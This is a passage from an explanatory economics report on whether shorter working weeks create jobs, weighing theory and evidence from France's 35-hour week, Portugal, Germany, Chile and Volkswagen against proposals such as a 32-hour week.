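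Across whole workforces, though, the model's worst case does not seem typical. Kapteyn and colleagues collect estimates from Britain, the Netherlands and Germany in which actual hours fell by 85 to 100 percent of the cut in standard hours. Many of these cuts were small or gradual. German metalworkers, for example, went from 40 hours to 35 in steps of about an hour over eleven years. A larger and faster cut, such as eight hours within four years, might lead to much more overtime.

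Whether an employer uses overtime or hires more staff depends largely on the fixed cost of each worker. At time and a half, overtime is cheaper than hiring only if that cost is more than half of weekly pay. In the claims office it is a fifth, before counting recruitment and training. If finding and training a claims assessor costs $20,000 and the average assessor stays for two years, that adds about $190 a week and brings the total close to two-fifths, which still favors hiring. With a premium of 25 percent, the French rate for the first eight hours of overtime, the threshold would be only a quarter of weekly pay, and the manager would choose overtime.

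Hart (2000) uses the same basic model to argue that cutting hours is one of the least sensible ways for a government to raise employment. *Work-Sharing* (Moutos and Scarth, 2000) compares a limit on hours with a tax on overtime that pays for a subsidy to employment. The tax makes extra hours more expensive and the subsidy makes extra workers cheaper, so an employer has a reason to hire even where fixed costs are high.

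### Skills and machines

The formula also treats 40 hours from one person as equal to 20 hours from each of two people. That is roughly true in some jobs, but in others each worker needs time to get started or to hand over to a colleague. And if two people on a team each work eight fewer hours a week, the employer needs only half of a new worker to replace those hours.

Skills are a bigger obstacle to hiring unemployed people. According to the IZA World of Labor review, people who work overtime tend to be more skilled than those who don't, so an unemployed person often can't do the work that a shorter week frees up. The labour economist Richard Freeman has argued that a cut in hours could even reduce demand for less skilled workers. If a senior assessor must approve every claim and the office can't find more assessors, a 32-hour week for assessors slows approvals and leaves the clerks with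 less to do.

A factory employer also has to consider how long the machines run. If a plant runs only one shift, a shorter week leaves expensive machinery idle for longer, and hiring more people for that shift means more people sharing the same machines. When EEAG allows for this, the "− 1" in its formula disappears. A one percent cut in hours at full weekly pay then lowers employment by η percent, so employment falls at any elasticity.

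An employer's usual remedy for a shorter working week is to add shifts. Tsoukatou (2019), in *Examination of the Correlation Between Working Time Reduction and Employment*, gives the example of a plant that replaces two eight-hour shifts with three six-hour ones and runs for 18 hours a day instead of 16. The extra output from the same machines can help to pay for the extra staff. *Job Sharing and Employment* calls longer operating hours a key prerequisite for job gains.

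Calmfors and Hoel (1989), in *Work Sharing, Employment and Shiftwork*, were more sceptical. In their model, companies tend to run their machines for longer instead of hiring, and a shorter week is still likely to reduce employment. There is some evidence from France on the first step of the argument. Gilles (2014), in *Evaluating the impact of a working time regulation on capital operating time*, compared manufacturers that adopted the 35-hour week with others that did not. In companies with more than 20 workers, equipment ran for as long as before because managers had added shifts. Companies can therefore avoid leaving machinery idle, at least where shift work is already common, as it was in French manufacturing. Idle equipment matters much less in offices where people work on laptops.

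### Employers who set wages

So far we have assumed that the employer cannot influence the going wage. An employer with few local competitors (a monopsonist) can offer long hours at low pay because workers lack better options. Some people refuse those jobs. A legal limit on hours makes the jobs more attractive, so more people apply and employment can rise. According to Tsoukatou's summary of the theory, this works only for small cuts, because with a large cut the employer loses more output than the extra applicants can make up for.

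In *Working time reductions and monopsony power*, Germain (2025) tested these ideas on Belgium's first limit on working time, a nine-hour day in coal mines from 1910. The case is useful because the government added no subsidies or wage rules, and employers at that time could cut wages. Germain digitised records from nearly every mine in the country and compared mines that had to shorten the day with mines that already complied. The affected mines employed 3.4 percent more people on average, with all the extra jobs underground. A one percent cut in underground hours raised underground employment by 0.52 percent, about half the increase needed to replace the lost hours.

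The shorter hours cut profits at the affected mines by 70 percent in the first year, though profits later recovered. Underground workers' daily earnings fell by 2.8 percent, much less than their hours, so their hourly pay rose on average. Hourly pay rose at large mines but fell at small ones. Germain attributes this difference to large mines needing more new workers to keep producing and having to offer higher wages to attract them.

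The Belgian result is encouraging for supporters of a shorter week, but the monopsony argument probably applies only weakly to job losses from AI. In that argument, shorter hours raise employment by attracting people who had turned down bad jobs, and an employer who has just automated a fifth of the work is unlikely to be short of applicants.

Employers' power to set wages can also reduce employment when the working week is cut. Hoel and Vale modelled companies that raise pay to stop trained workers from leaving. A shorter week gives a company fewer hours of work for the same training, so it has more reason to keep the workers it has trained. But because every company raises pay, none becomes more attractive than its rivals, and quitting falls only once higher unemployment makes it risky.

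### What happens when pay is open to bargaining

Many workers bargain over pay, individually or through a union, so a government that cuts hours without legislating on pay can't assume that weekly pay will fall too. EEAG reviewed three studies, covering Germany, Sweden and a group of rich countries. In all three, hourly pay rose by about one percent for every one percent cut in hours, which left weekly pay roughly unchanged. But one Dutch estimate was about half as large, and Houpis argued that in many bargaining models hourly pay need not rise much. Kapteyn and colleagues, who produced the estimate for the group of rich countries, found no evidence that shorter hours had raised employment there.

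In *Employment and distributional effects of restricting working time*, Marimon and Zilibotti (2000) built a model in which pay adjusts after the law changes. Companies spend money to fill vacancies and then bargain with each recruit. Each company also has a fixed resource, such as its managers' skill, so each extra hour of work is worth less to it than the last. With realistic numbers, cutting the week from 40 hours to 35 raises employment by 0.23 percent and lowers output by about 9 percent. Weekly pay also falls by about 9 percent, less than the 12.5 percent fall in hours, so companies pay more per hour.

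Even that tiny gain becomes a loss if the cut is too large, if companies can freely adjust all their capital (for instance, by investing abroad), or if extra free time makes workers value money more and so bargain harder. If the law allows overtime and the premium goes to the workers, the two sides can agree a lower basic rate that leaves total pay and hours unchanged. A ban on reducing pay, like the one in the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, would make that harder for existing staff.

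Workers in the model nevertheless have good reason to want the law. Without a limit they work 44 hours a week, but employed workers would be best off working about 29. When everyone works less, labour is scarcer and the hourly wage rises. Each worker would still like to work extra hours at the higher wage, so the limit has to be compulsory. In one version of the model, a 29-hour limit makes both employed and unemployed workers 16 percent better off, lowers profits by 25 percent and reduces unemployment only from 8 percent to 7.5 percent.

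## Did France's 35-hour week create jobs?

France lowered its standard working week from 39 hours to 35 mainly to reduce unemployment. The government hoped that sharing out work would create 700,000 to one million jobs. According to *Que reste-t-il des 35 heures ?*, a French television programme broadcast by Public Sénat in November 2026, the law created only 350,000 jobs, with no lasting fall in unemployment. The most detailed study so far, published the month before, gives good reason to doubt even that number. It finds that the reform as a whole left employment unchanged, and that employment would have fallen if the state had not cut payroll taxes at the same time.

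### The laws

French governments have always treated working time as their responsibility, which Boisard, in *Working Time Policy in France*, considers unique in Europe. In 1982 a new Socialist government lowered the standard week from 40 hours to 39, and most workers kept their monthly pay. The government had planned to continue to 35 hours but stopped at 39.

In 1996 a conservative majority revived the idea as a voluntary scheme. Under the Robien law, a company that cut hours by 10 percent and hired 10 percent more staff paid 40 percent less in employer social contributions for a year, then 30 percent less for six more years. A company in difficulty could get similar relief for avoiding dismissals.

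Lionel Jospin's left-wing government then made the shorter week the general rule through two laws named after the labour minister, Martine Aubry. The first, passed in 1998, set the standard week at 35 hours from January 2000 for companies with more than 20 employees and from January 2002 for smaller ones. It also subsidised companies that moved early if they cut hours by a tenth and created or saved jobs equal to 6 percent of their workforce. The second law, passed in January 2000, dropped the jobs condition and gave a lasting payroll tax cut to companies that signed an agreement on the 35-hour week. The cut was largest for low-paid staff. It could reach 11 percent, according to *Cornell study finds France's shorter workweek had unequal effects on workers* (2026).

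A worker who moves from 39 hours to 35 on the same monthly pay earns 11.4 percent more per hour (39/35 = 1.114). But employers could keep a longer week if they paid the overtime premium, normally 25 percent. If a company kept someone on 39 hours at the old hourly rate, the premium on the four overtime hours added one hour's pay, which raised the weekly wage by only 2.6 percent. Many employers must have found this an attractive alternative to reorganising the whole company, and it's one reason a large minority of the companies covered by the 2000 deadline were still on the old week in 2001.

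The right returned to power in 2002 and loosened the rules without repealing them. A 2003 law allowed more overtime and ended the link between the tax cuts and the 35-hour week, so a company could claim the relief with a 39-hour week. In 2007 President Nicolas Sarkozy, who had campaigned on the slogan "work more to earn more", exempted overtime pay from income tax. A 2008 law let companies negotiate their own overtime limits. Askenazy's *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* describes these changes as a progressive removal of the 35-hour laws, although 35 hours remains the legal threshold. Researchers measuring the effect on jobs therefore have only about three years of the reform in its original form to study.

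### The 1982 cut

The earlier reform is in one respect easier to evaluate, because the government did not pair it with a general payroll tax cut for employers. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz compared people who worked 40 hours before the change with people who already worked slightly less, whom the new standard did not affect, and checked who still had a job afterwards. In *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed*, written shortly before the 35-hour week took effect, they estimate that the one-hour cut caused employment losses of 2 to 4 percent, depending on the data and the method.

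Those are big losses for a 2.5 percent cut in hours. Workers on the minimum wage did worst. Crépon and Kramarz explain that an employer can recover the cost of a shorter week from most staff by holding back their next few raises, but not from minimum-wage workers, because their monthly wage cannot fall. The employer has to bear the full increase in their hourly cost or let them go.

The study follows affected workers and doesn't count all the jobs in the economy. If a company dismissed a 40-hour worker and later hired somebody else for 39 hours, the estimate includes the first person's job loss but may not include the second person's new job. Crépon and Kramarz also found extra job creation, as well as extra job destruction, among minimum-wage workers. Their result is strong evidence that the cut harmed some of the people it was meant to help, but weaker evidence about total employment.

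### The labour ministry's 350,000 jobs

Alain Gubian and three other economists at the labour ministry estimated that the shorter week created nearly 350,000 extra jobs between 1998 and 2002, a figure French politicians still quote. Their study, published in a special issue of a journal of Insee, the national statistics office, compared companies that had moved to a shorter week with similar companies that had not, and scaled up the difference to the whole market sector. The extra jobs equalled a little over 2 percent of France's private-sector employees, who then numbered roughly 15 million.

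Gubian and colleagues argued that the reform created these jobs because it kept labour costs under control. Payroll tax cuts covered part of the rise in hourly pay, unions accepted smaller raises for a year or two in exchange for the free time, and staff produced more per hour. The ministry's reasoning implies that shorter hours without these offsets would have created fewer jobs or none.

It is hard to know what would have happened to the same companies without the reform. Companies that expect to grow have the most to gain from a subsidy that depends on hiring, because the state then pays for workers they wanted to hire anyway. If growing companies signed up first, their employment would have risen faster than other companies' even if the shorter week had no effect. The ministry's economists tried to compare similar companies, but they could not match them on managers' expectations, which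 the data did not include.

Competition also complicates the comparison. Companies that received tax cuts for moving to 35 hours could undercut rivals that stayed on 39, particularly in low-wage industries, where the tax cuts were largest. Any job that moved from a 39-hour company to a 35-hour one as a result would widen the measured gap between them without adding to total employment.

### Company size and the Alsace holidays

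To avoid these problems, researchers looked for companies or places that the law treated differently for reasons unconnected with their prospects. Large companies had to comply two years before small ones, so Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá used the national labour force survey to compare workers on either side of the size limit before and after 2000. Workers in large companies became more likely to take a second job, and some moved to small companies to keep working longer hours. Employers replaced others with unemployed people, whom they could pay less. Fewer of the people directly affected by the law stayed in work, but the net effect on total employment was too small to distinguish from zero.

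These moves also distort the comparison, because each worker who leaves a large company for a small one counts twice, as a loss for the large company and a gain for the small one. The second jobs suggest that some workers wanted extra income more than extra free time.

Matthieu Chemin and Étienne Wasmer compared employment in Alsace-Moselle with employment in the rest of France. Alsace and the neighbouring department of Moselle belonged to Germany until 1918 and kept some local laws, including two public holidays that the rest of France does not have. Employers there could count those two days towards the required cut in hours, so they had to reduce hours less. If shorter hours create jobs, employment should have grown more slowly in Alsace-Moselle than elsewhere. Chemin and Wasmer found no significant difference and concluded that the 35-hour week had probably not created jobs.

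The sociologist Olivier Godechot re-examined their study and disputed that one region could settle the question. A rough calculation supports him. Someone who works 39 hours a week for 46 weeks works about 1,800 hours a year, so two days, or about 16 hours, are about 0.9 percent of the total. Working time in Alsace-Moselle therefore had to fall by about 0.9 percent less than in the rest of the country. Even if every lost hour had gone to a new recruit, employment would have differed by only about 0.9 percent, and a good year for the region's car factories could hide a difference of that size. The result is a fair reason to doubt claims that the reform created a very large number of jobs, but it cannot rule out a modest gain.

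### Separating shorter hours from tax cuts

Unlike these studies, *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity* (Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, 2026) can separate the effect of shorter hours from that of the tax cuts. The five economists worked for nearly five years with payroll records covering every private-sector worker in France, matched with company accounts and tax claims. They presented their results in July 2026 and released the full paper in October.

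They start with the same gap between deadlines as Estevão and Sá. They mainly compare companies that had 22 to 48 employees in 1997 with companies that had 10 to 18. The larger companies had to adopt the 35-hour week in 2000, and the smaller ones had until 2002. They leave out companies close to the size limit and group the rest by their size before the government announced the reform, so a company could not change groups by staying small to avoid the law. They compare companies within the same industry and province, and their records go back to 1994, which lets them check whether the two groups were growing at similar rates before the reform.

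Small companies could also move to 35 hours early and claim the tax cuts, and some did, so the comparison measures the effect of the requirement to switch beyond the effect of the tax cuts. By 2001 the larger companies were 35 percentage points more likely to be on the 35-hour week, and their average week was two hours shorter than at the smaller companies, but employment had grown at the same rate in both groups.

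To separate the two halves of the reform, Carry and colleagues use the fact that companies had different amounts to lose and gain from it. The shorter week matters most in a company where nearly everyone is full-time, since part-timers on 20 hours are already below the new standard. The tax cut matters most where wages are low. Consider an engineering consultancy and a cleaning contractor, both with 30 full-time staff. Both have to cut hours, but only the contractor gets much tax relief. If employment at the consultancy falls by 4 percent compared with smaller consultancies, and employment at the contractor doesn't change compared with smaller contractors, the shorter week has cost 4 percent of jobs and the tax cut has won them back. Carry and colleagues do this with a statistical model and about 15,000 companies instead of two. (They have 117,048 annual observations over eight years.)

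| Effect on companies that had to switch | Whole reform | Shorter week without tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | No change | −4% |
| Total hours | −6% | −9.5% |
| Value added (output minus bought-in inputs) | −1% | −1.6% |

The 4 percent is an average over all the larger companies, including those that never switched and those that would have switched anyway. For a company that moved to 35 hours only because it had to, and had an average share of full-time staff, the estimated loss without tax cuts is 11.3 percent of jobs, with a wide margin of error from about 5 to about 18 percent. The standard week fell by 10.3 percent, so this estimate implies that each 1 percent cut in the week eliminated about 1 percent of jobs. The 1982 estimates imply a loss of 0.8 to 1.6 percent for the same cut. The two studies measure different things, so the similarity may be partly luck, but it is reassuring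 because the reforms were 18 years apart and the studies used different data.

Separating the effect of the shorter week from that of the tax relief depends on the assumption that the shorter week's effect grows in proportion to the share of full-time staff. The results could also be wrong if something else, perhaps the technology slump, hurt larger companies with many well-paid full-timers in 2000 or 2001 but spared similar smaller ones. Carry and colleagues therefore also look at companies that were in both the top 30 percent for full-time staff and the bottom 30 percent for expected tax relief, where the shorter week operated almost alone. Employment there fell by 4 percent, the same as in the model. A version of the model that sorts companies into broad groups, and so relies less on exact proportions, gives a somewhat larger loss.

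By their numbers, the average week fell by 5.7 hours at companies that switched because of the law, which is odd because the law lowered the standard by only four. The larger drop is partly due to these companies also moving towards part-time jobs, which raised the number of jobs under 35 hours as well as the number at 35. Some companies may also have shortened the week without appearing in the data as 35-hour companies. If so, the effects per switching company, including the 11.3 percent, are overstated, but the averages in the table are unaffected.

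### Why costs rose so little

Hourly pay rose by much less than the 11.4 percent implied on paper. *France cut the workweek to 35 hours to boost hiring* (Miller, 2026) reports that hourly wages in the larger companies rose by 2.1 percent relative to the smaller ones. Most of the gap arises because the law caused only about a third of the larger companies to switch to 35 hours. Among those that did, the rise was 5.1 percent. Employers recovered much of the rest by holding back raises between the announcement in 1998 and the deadline in 2000, as the ministry's economists had said. Full-time staff who stayed with a larger company got 4 percent more per hour.

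The tax cuts, which 86 percent of the switching companies claimed, offset about 60 percent of the wage increase. Average hourly labour cost ended up less than one percent higher. None of the tax money went into higher wages. Carry and colleagues suggest this was because the government had presented the cuts as compensation for companies.

It is still puzzling that a 2 percent rise in average hourly pay would have eliminated 4 percent of jobs, when each worker was also supplying fewer hours. The cost formula in the previous section would need an implausibly high elasticity to produce such a loss. The explanation is probably that hourly costs rose much more than the average at some companies. Minimum-wage workers who moved to 35 hours were legally guaranteed their old monthly pay, so their hourly cost rose by the full 11.4 percent, and in some companies they were a large part of the staff.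 Crépon and Kramarz found the same mechanism in the 1982 workweek reduction.

### The price of each job saved

The tax cuts cost 63 percent of an annual gross wage for each job saved, or €12,600 for a job paying €20,000 a year. The net cost to the public budget was lower, because a person who keeps a job pays taxes and doesn't draw unemployment benefit. Judged by net cost, the tax cuts were not obviously a waste of money.

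But the shorter week would otherwise have destroyed the jobs in this calculation, so France paid €12,600 per job to return to the number of jobs it started with. In return, people got more free time. That may have been worth the money, since millions of people worked less for the same monthly pay and output fell by only one percent in the companies required to switch. But the government had promoted the policy as a way to create jobs, and the same tax cuts without a shorter week would probably have done that, raising employment in the larger companies by an estimated 4 percent or so.

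Supporters of a shorter week elsewhere can cite the French result only if their proposal includes a similar subsidy. The Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act has no payroll tax cut, and moving to 32 hours on full pay raises hourly pay more than twice as much as the French reform did on paper. If any of the French evidence is a guide to such a law, it is the job loss from the shorter week without the subsidy.

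### Managers gained and other staff lost

The total number of jobs did not change, but the mix shifted from less skilled jobs to more skilled ones. In companies that switched because of the law, the number of managers and professionals rose by an amount equal to 2.6 percent of the company's total jobs in 1997, and the number of other employees fell by almost the same amount. For managers and professionals, the reform worked as promised. Each of them worked less, many by taking extra days of holiday, and companies hired enough additional people to make up the hours.

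*The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (Roussille, Carry and colleagues, 2026), an earlier summary of the same research, reports, however, that both employment and earnings fell for lower-skilled workers, while the earnings of higher-skilled workers did not change. Elio Nimier-David, one of the five economists, attributes the losses to how companies reorganised, according to *Cornell study finds France's shorter workweek had unequal effects on workers*. Employers looked for ways to get more output from each hour, so they needed fewer lower-skilled staff, and they offered more of the remaining jobs part-time. Some people who already worked less than 39 hours a week also had their hours cut.

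A manager's work is hard to speed up or automate, so an employer who loses four hours of it has to find another manager, whereas employers can often rearrange a packing line so that seven people do the work of eight. This may be why the tax cuts, which were aimed at low-paid jobs, did not fully protect them. Some of the rise in managers may also come from reclassifying existing employees. Managers and similar professionals held about a tenth of French jobs, so an increase equal to 2.6 percent of all jobs is very large for that group, and larger than a four-hour cut should require. The second Aubry law let companies count many managers' working time in days instead of hours, which gave employers a reason to promote people into that category.

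Carry and colleagues calculate that lower-skilled workers bore 70 percent of the fall in output, through a smaller total wage bill, and company profits bore the other 30 percent. At least in these companies, work became less equally distributed by skill, although the policy was meant to share it more equally.

### How output held up

Hours fell by 6 percent but value added fell by only one percent, so value added per hour rose by about 5 percent (0.99/0.94 = 1.053). This was partly because the remaining workers were more skilled on average, each hour of work had more equipment behind it, and companies tend to cut their least productive hours first. After allowing for these effects, Carry and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity, meaning output for a given quantity of labour and capital, rose by 2 percent. *Working Time Reduction, Employment, and Productivity*, an earlier version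 of the study by Carry, Montialoux and colleagues, put the rise at 3 percent.

The gain came from the shorter week, not the tax cuts. Worker surveys suggest that it came partly from better organisation and partly from what Carry and colleagues call work intensification, meaning that staff had to work harder to do nearly as much in less time.

The gain is also far too small to keep output constant, since a company going from 39 hours to 35 with the same staff needs 11.4 percent more output per hour. The French experience therefore gives only limited support to campaigners who expect better-rested workers to make up for the lost hours.

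### Did the jobs reappear elsewhere?

If smaller companies hired the workers that larger ones shed, as with Estevão and Sá's movers, the measured job loss would be too big. Carry and colleagues check for this by comparing local labour markets, the areas within which people commute to work. The 2000 deadline affected a large part of the workforce in some areas, where most people had full-time jobs in companies with more than 20 employees, and few workers in others. A worker who moves from a large company to a small one nearby is still employed in the same area, so the move does not count as a job loss.

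Employment grew more slowly in areas with more affected jobs, by roughly the 5 percent that the company estimates predict. This effect is larger than the zero estimated for the whole reform because tax relief varied less between areas than adoption of the 35-hour week did, so the local comparison mostly measures the effect of shorter hours. It also includes very large companies and companies that opened or closed, which the main comparison leaves out. The split by skill also appears at the local level.

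So the lost jobs did not simply move to nearby companies. The local evidence still has a weakness, because areas with many large employers differ in other ways from areas with few. They may have more factories, for example, in which case a slowdown in world trade would hurt them more whatever the length of the working week. The local evidence is most persuasive as support for the company evidence, since the two are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction for the same reason.

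### Can both estimates be right?

The ministry's estimate of 350,000 jobs and the more recent finding of no change differ mostly because the two teams chose their comparison groups differently. When Carry and colleagues compare companies that adopted the 35-hour week with companies that did not, without regard to why, the shorter week appears to raise employment by 6.6 percent, and claiming the tax cut appears to raise it by a further 11 percent. When they use only the differences in adoption caused by the size limit, the 6.6 percent gain becomes the 11.3 percent loss. Companies that were going to hire anyway were evidently more likely to sign up. The ministry's method was more careful than this raw comparison, but it was open to the same error.

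The two estimates also concern different companies. The recent study measures the effect on companies that switched only because the law required it, and provides little evidence about those that volunteered under the Robien law or the first Aubry law. Volunteers probably found shorter hours easier to manage, and the early subsidies required them to create or save jobs, so some of the ministry's 350,000 jobs may be real. If about half of private-sector employees had moved to the new week by 2002, 350,000 jobs would mean a 4 or 5 percent rise in employment at their companies. That is well outside the range of the recent estimate for companies that were forced to switch, which is a loss of 0.3 percent from the whole reform, tax cuts included, with a margin of about 2 percentage points either way.

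To the extent that the 350,000 jobs existed, the tax cuts could account for many of them. The ministry estimated the effect of the whole package, and the recent study finds that the tax cuts raised employment while the shorter week lowered it. The ministry's figure is therefore not evidence that shorter hours create jobs. Nor is the 4 percent loss the effect of the Aubry laws, because French workers never faced the shorter week without the tax cuts. Like France, other European countries saw no net rise in employment, according to estimates published by CEPR.

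Neither study provides much evidence about the long run. The comparison between large and small companies ends in 2001, because the smaller ones had to follow the same rule from January 2002. That leaves only two years of results after the large companies' deadline. Employers take longer than that to replace equipment, so the job losses from higher hourly costs could have grown later, as the European economists who studied the Siemens deals would expect. Productivity could also have kept improving as companies learned to work with shorter schedules. The 2003 law changed the rules before either effect could show clearly in the data.

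France introduced the 35-hour week during a strong recovery, when companies were hiring and some already had trouble finding skilled staff. In a slump, with many experienced people out of work, employers would have a larger choice of recruits to fill the hours lost to a shorter week, but they would be less able to afford a rise in hourly pay.

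## What happened when other countries and companies cut hours?

Cuts in hours at full pay have mostly failed to create jobs, while two cuts that also lowered weekly pay did protect or create jobs in an emergency. France gave employers tax relief in return for the 35-hour week. Portugal, Italy and Slovenia shortened the standard week around the same time and gave employers nothing, so they are a closer match for a law like the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. West German unions won shorter hours at full pay through bargaining. The two cuts that lowered weekly pay were at Volkswagen in 1994 and across the United States in 1933.

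### Five European reforms

*The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) looked for a common effect in five national laws from 1995 to 2007.

| Country | Change in standard week | Compulsory from | Employees affected | Help for employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 44 to 40 hours | 1997–98 | Over 60% | None |
| Italy | 48 to 40 | 1998 | 18% | None |
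| France | 39 to 35 | 2000 | 80% | Payroll tax cuts |
| Belgium | 40 to 38 | 2003 | 33% | One-off payroll tax cut |
| Slovenia | 42 to 40 | 2003 | 21% | None |

Italy's cut looks the largest but changed little, because most Italian union agreements already set a week well below 48 hours. Monthly pay stayed the same in Portugal, France and Slovenia, while the Italian law did not mention pay.

The three economists split each country's industries into two groups by how many people worked longer than the new limit before the reform, then compared how the groups developed afterwards. In the simplest version of the comparison, annual hours per worker fell by 1.4 percent more in the heavily affected industries. If companies had replaced all the lost hours with new staff, employment there would have risen by about 1.4 percent, but it fell by 2.6 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points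 either way. That range rules out full work-sharing but includes anything from a loss of almost 6 percent to a gain of 0.7 percent. Hourly pay rose by 1.5 percent and value added per hour by 1.1 percent, but both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

These estimates are relative: they measure the difference between groups that the law affected to different degrees. Suppose a law reduces employment by 4 percent in construction, where 60 percent of staff work more hours than the new limit, and by 3 percent in wholesale trade, where 45 percent do. The method subtracts one loss from the other and finds a loss of 1 percent, although both industries lost at least three times that. It would understate job gains in the same way. It also misses effects that spread across the whole economy, such as extra spending by newly hired workers. The method would capture the full effect only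 if the law had no effect on the comparison industries.

Batut and colleagues got similar results when they left out France and Belgium, the two countries that helped employers. They suggest that strong economic growth may have offset the higher cost of labour, or that employers had been using their market power to hold pay down and could afford to raise it. They can't tell these explanations apart with their data.

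### Portugal's cut from 44 hours to 40

Portugal provides the clearest evidence on cutting hours without reducing pay or offering a subsidy. A newly elected Socialist government lowered the standard week from 44 hours to 42 in 1997 and 40 in 1998, and employers could not reduce monthly pay to match. Overtime cost 50 percent extra for the first hour and 75 percent extra after that, so hardly any company used it.

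*Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) compared about 58,000 companies that had at least one employee on more than 40 hours a week with about 15,000 that had none. It also covered companies whose week had already been shortened between 1991 and 1995 by agreements between unions and employers' associations.

| Change relative to unaffected companies | 1996 law | Earlier agreements |
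|---|---|---|
| Standard week | −2.8 hours | −1.3 hours |
| Hourly pay | +6.1% | +3.0% |
| Sales per hour worked | +4.4% | +3.6% |
| Sales | −4.0% | No change |
| Total hours | −9.0% | −4.5% |
| Employment | −2.0% | −0.7% (not distinguishable from zero) |

Companies affected by the law shrank by hiring less. New hires, as a share of the previous year's staff, fell by 2.4 percentage points. Departures also fell, by 0.9 points, probably because fewer people wanted to leave a job that now offered the same pay for a shorter week. The reform therefore benefited people who already had jobs in 1996 but left fewer openings for people looking for work.

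Asai and colleagues divide the changes in total hours and employment by the rise in hourly pay, which gives elasticities of −1.48 for hours and −0.33 for employment. The hours elasticity includes the direct effect of the law, which shortened the average worker's week by about 6 percent and so would have reduced total hours by roughly that much even if no employer had changed its hiring. The employment elasticity is more useful here because it shows that employment fell by about a third of 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in hourly pay. At that rate, the 25 percent rise implied by a 32-hour week at full pay would eliminate about 8 percent of jobs, although a rise four times as large as Portugal's could have quite different effects. In the employment formula given earlier, the Portuguese results imply an elasticity of about two, the same as EEAG's figure for a company with a fixed stock of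 equipment.

Higher productivity made up for much, but not all, of the lost time. The gain was largest in industries that rely heavily on machinery, which also lost the most jobs, so some employers probably replaced labour with equipment. Hotels and restaurants had no gain in sales per hour and the largest drop in sales. Manufacturers did not reduce employment.

The small margin of error understates the uncertainty in the 2 percent job loss, because the unaffected companies were more productive to begin with and twice as likely to be in the Lisbon area. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Lopes and Tondini, 2022), an earlier version by two of the same economists, compared companies according to which union agreements covered their staff. It found a job loss of less than 1 percent, which could not be distinguished from zero, and concluded that companies had passed some of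 the cost on to customers. The 2024 version found little sign of higher prices. Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours found that employment grew faster in the local labour markets that the reform affected most. Theirs is the only positive result among the Portuguese studies, but it includes new companies and people drawn into work by better hours, which a comparison of existing companies leaves out.

### West German agreements

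West German unions began to shorten the work week in 1985, one industry at a time, to create jobs. *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked* (Hunt, 1996) reports that hourly pay rose by 2 to 3 percent for each hour cut from the standard week, enough to keep monthly earnings level with those in other industries.

Hunt's estimates of the effect on jobs became less favourable over time. In a 1996 draft of *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, she estimated that each one-hour cut in the working week between 1984 and 1989 raised employment by 0.3 to 0.7 percent. One hour is 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week, so employers replaced at most about a quarter of the lost time. Total hours fell by 2 to 3 percent, although workers as a group earned more. The results for 1990 to 1994 were worse, and the published version (Hunt 1999) concludes that the agreements may have reduced employment over the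 whole decade.

### Chile and Brazil

Chile lowered its standard week from 48 hours to 45 in January 2005. Employers got no subsidy and could not cut monthly pay. *Do reductions of standard hours affect employment transitions?* (Sánchez, 2010) compared people who had worked 46 to 48 hours with people who had worked 44 or 45. Hourly pay rose for the first group, but they were no more likely to lose their jobs. Brazil's 1988 constitution cut the week from 48 hours to 44. According to Lopes and Tondini, a study by Gustavo Gonzaga and two colleagues also found no effect on job losses there.

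More notice probably makes a cut in hours cheaper for employers, but these cases don't show that it determines the effect on employment. Chile's Congress passed its law in 2001, so employers had more than three years to reorganise and hold back raises, which might explain the result there. But Brazil's limit took effect as soon as the new constitution did, and job losses did not rise there either. West German unions spread their cuts over a decade, and the cuts may still have reduced employment.

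A better explanation is that both studies, like the one on France's 1982 cut, followed only people who already had jobs. Such a study in Portugal would have found fewer people leaving their jobs but missed the fall in hiring.

National laws are also hard to study because they change the job market for everyone, including the workers researchers use for comparison. *Working hours policy reform* (Tejada and Villena-Roldán, 2025), a preliminary study, therefore estimates how employment across Chile responded to falling hours between 2000 and 2008. When average hours fell by 2.1, the share of people in private salaried jobs dropped by 1 percentage point, and the share who were self-employed, to whom the limit on hours does not apply, rose by 1.4 points. Total employment rose by 1.9 points within two years.

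Supporters of shorter hours could count that as a success, but some of the newly self-employed had presumably failed to find a salaried job, and labour income fell, particularly in more flexible kinds of work. A gain of 1.4 points and a loss of 1 point leave a net gain of only 0.4, so most of the rise in total employment must have come from other kinds of work or from error in the estimates.

### Volkswagen and the German metal industry

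In late 1993 Volkswagen calculated that it did not need about 30,000 of the roughly 100,000 workers at its West German plants. The company and IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, agreed to cut the week from 36 hours to 28.8 from January 1994. Annual pay fell by about 16 percent, but hours fell by 20 percent, so hourly pay rose by about 5 percent. Monthly pay stayed roughly level, mainly because the company spread annual bonuses over the year instead of paying them as lump sums. In return, Volkswagen promised not to dismiss anyone for economic reasons for two years, and the two sides later extended the deal.

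The agreement prevented mass dismissals, but the shorter week can't account for all 30,000 jobs. Taking 7.2 hours a week from 100,000 people removes as much work as dismissing 20,000 of them. Volkswagen dealt with the rest of its surplus in other ways, including early retirement. It is also hard to know how many people Volkswagen would otherwise have dismissed, because there is no similar carmaker that kept the old week to compare it with.

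Volkswagen's 28.8-hour week ended in 2006. The company's labour costs were well above its rivals', and IG Metall accepted 33 hours for production workers and 34 for office staff at the same monthly pay, in exchange for promises of new models for the German plants. Volkswagen had shortened the week in 1993 because it had too little work for its staff, and it lengthened the week in 2006 because each hour of work cost too much. Both changes were meant to protect jobs. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of longer working hours* concludes that a longer standard week can protect jobs in companies under competitive pressure.

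IG Metall and the employers extended the idea to the rest of the metal industry in 1994. A company could cut the working week to 30 hours, with lower pay, if it ruled out dismissals for the duration. A 2018 agreement gave individual workers the right to a 28-hour week for up to two years, also at lower pay, but it was mainly meant to give them time for family and other commitments. The industry agreement that ran from November 2024 to October 2026 kept the 35-hour standard, raised pay by 2 percent and then 3.1 percent, and let more people exchange part of a bonus for days off.

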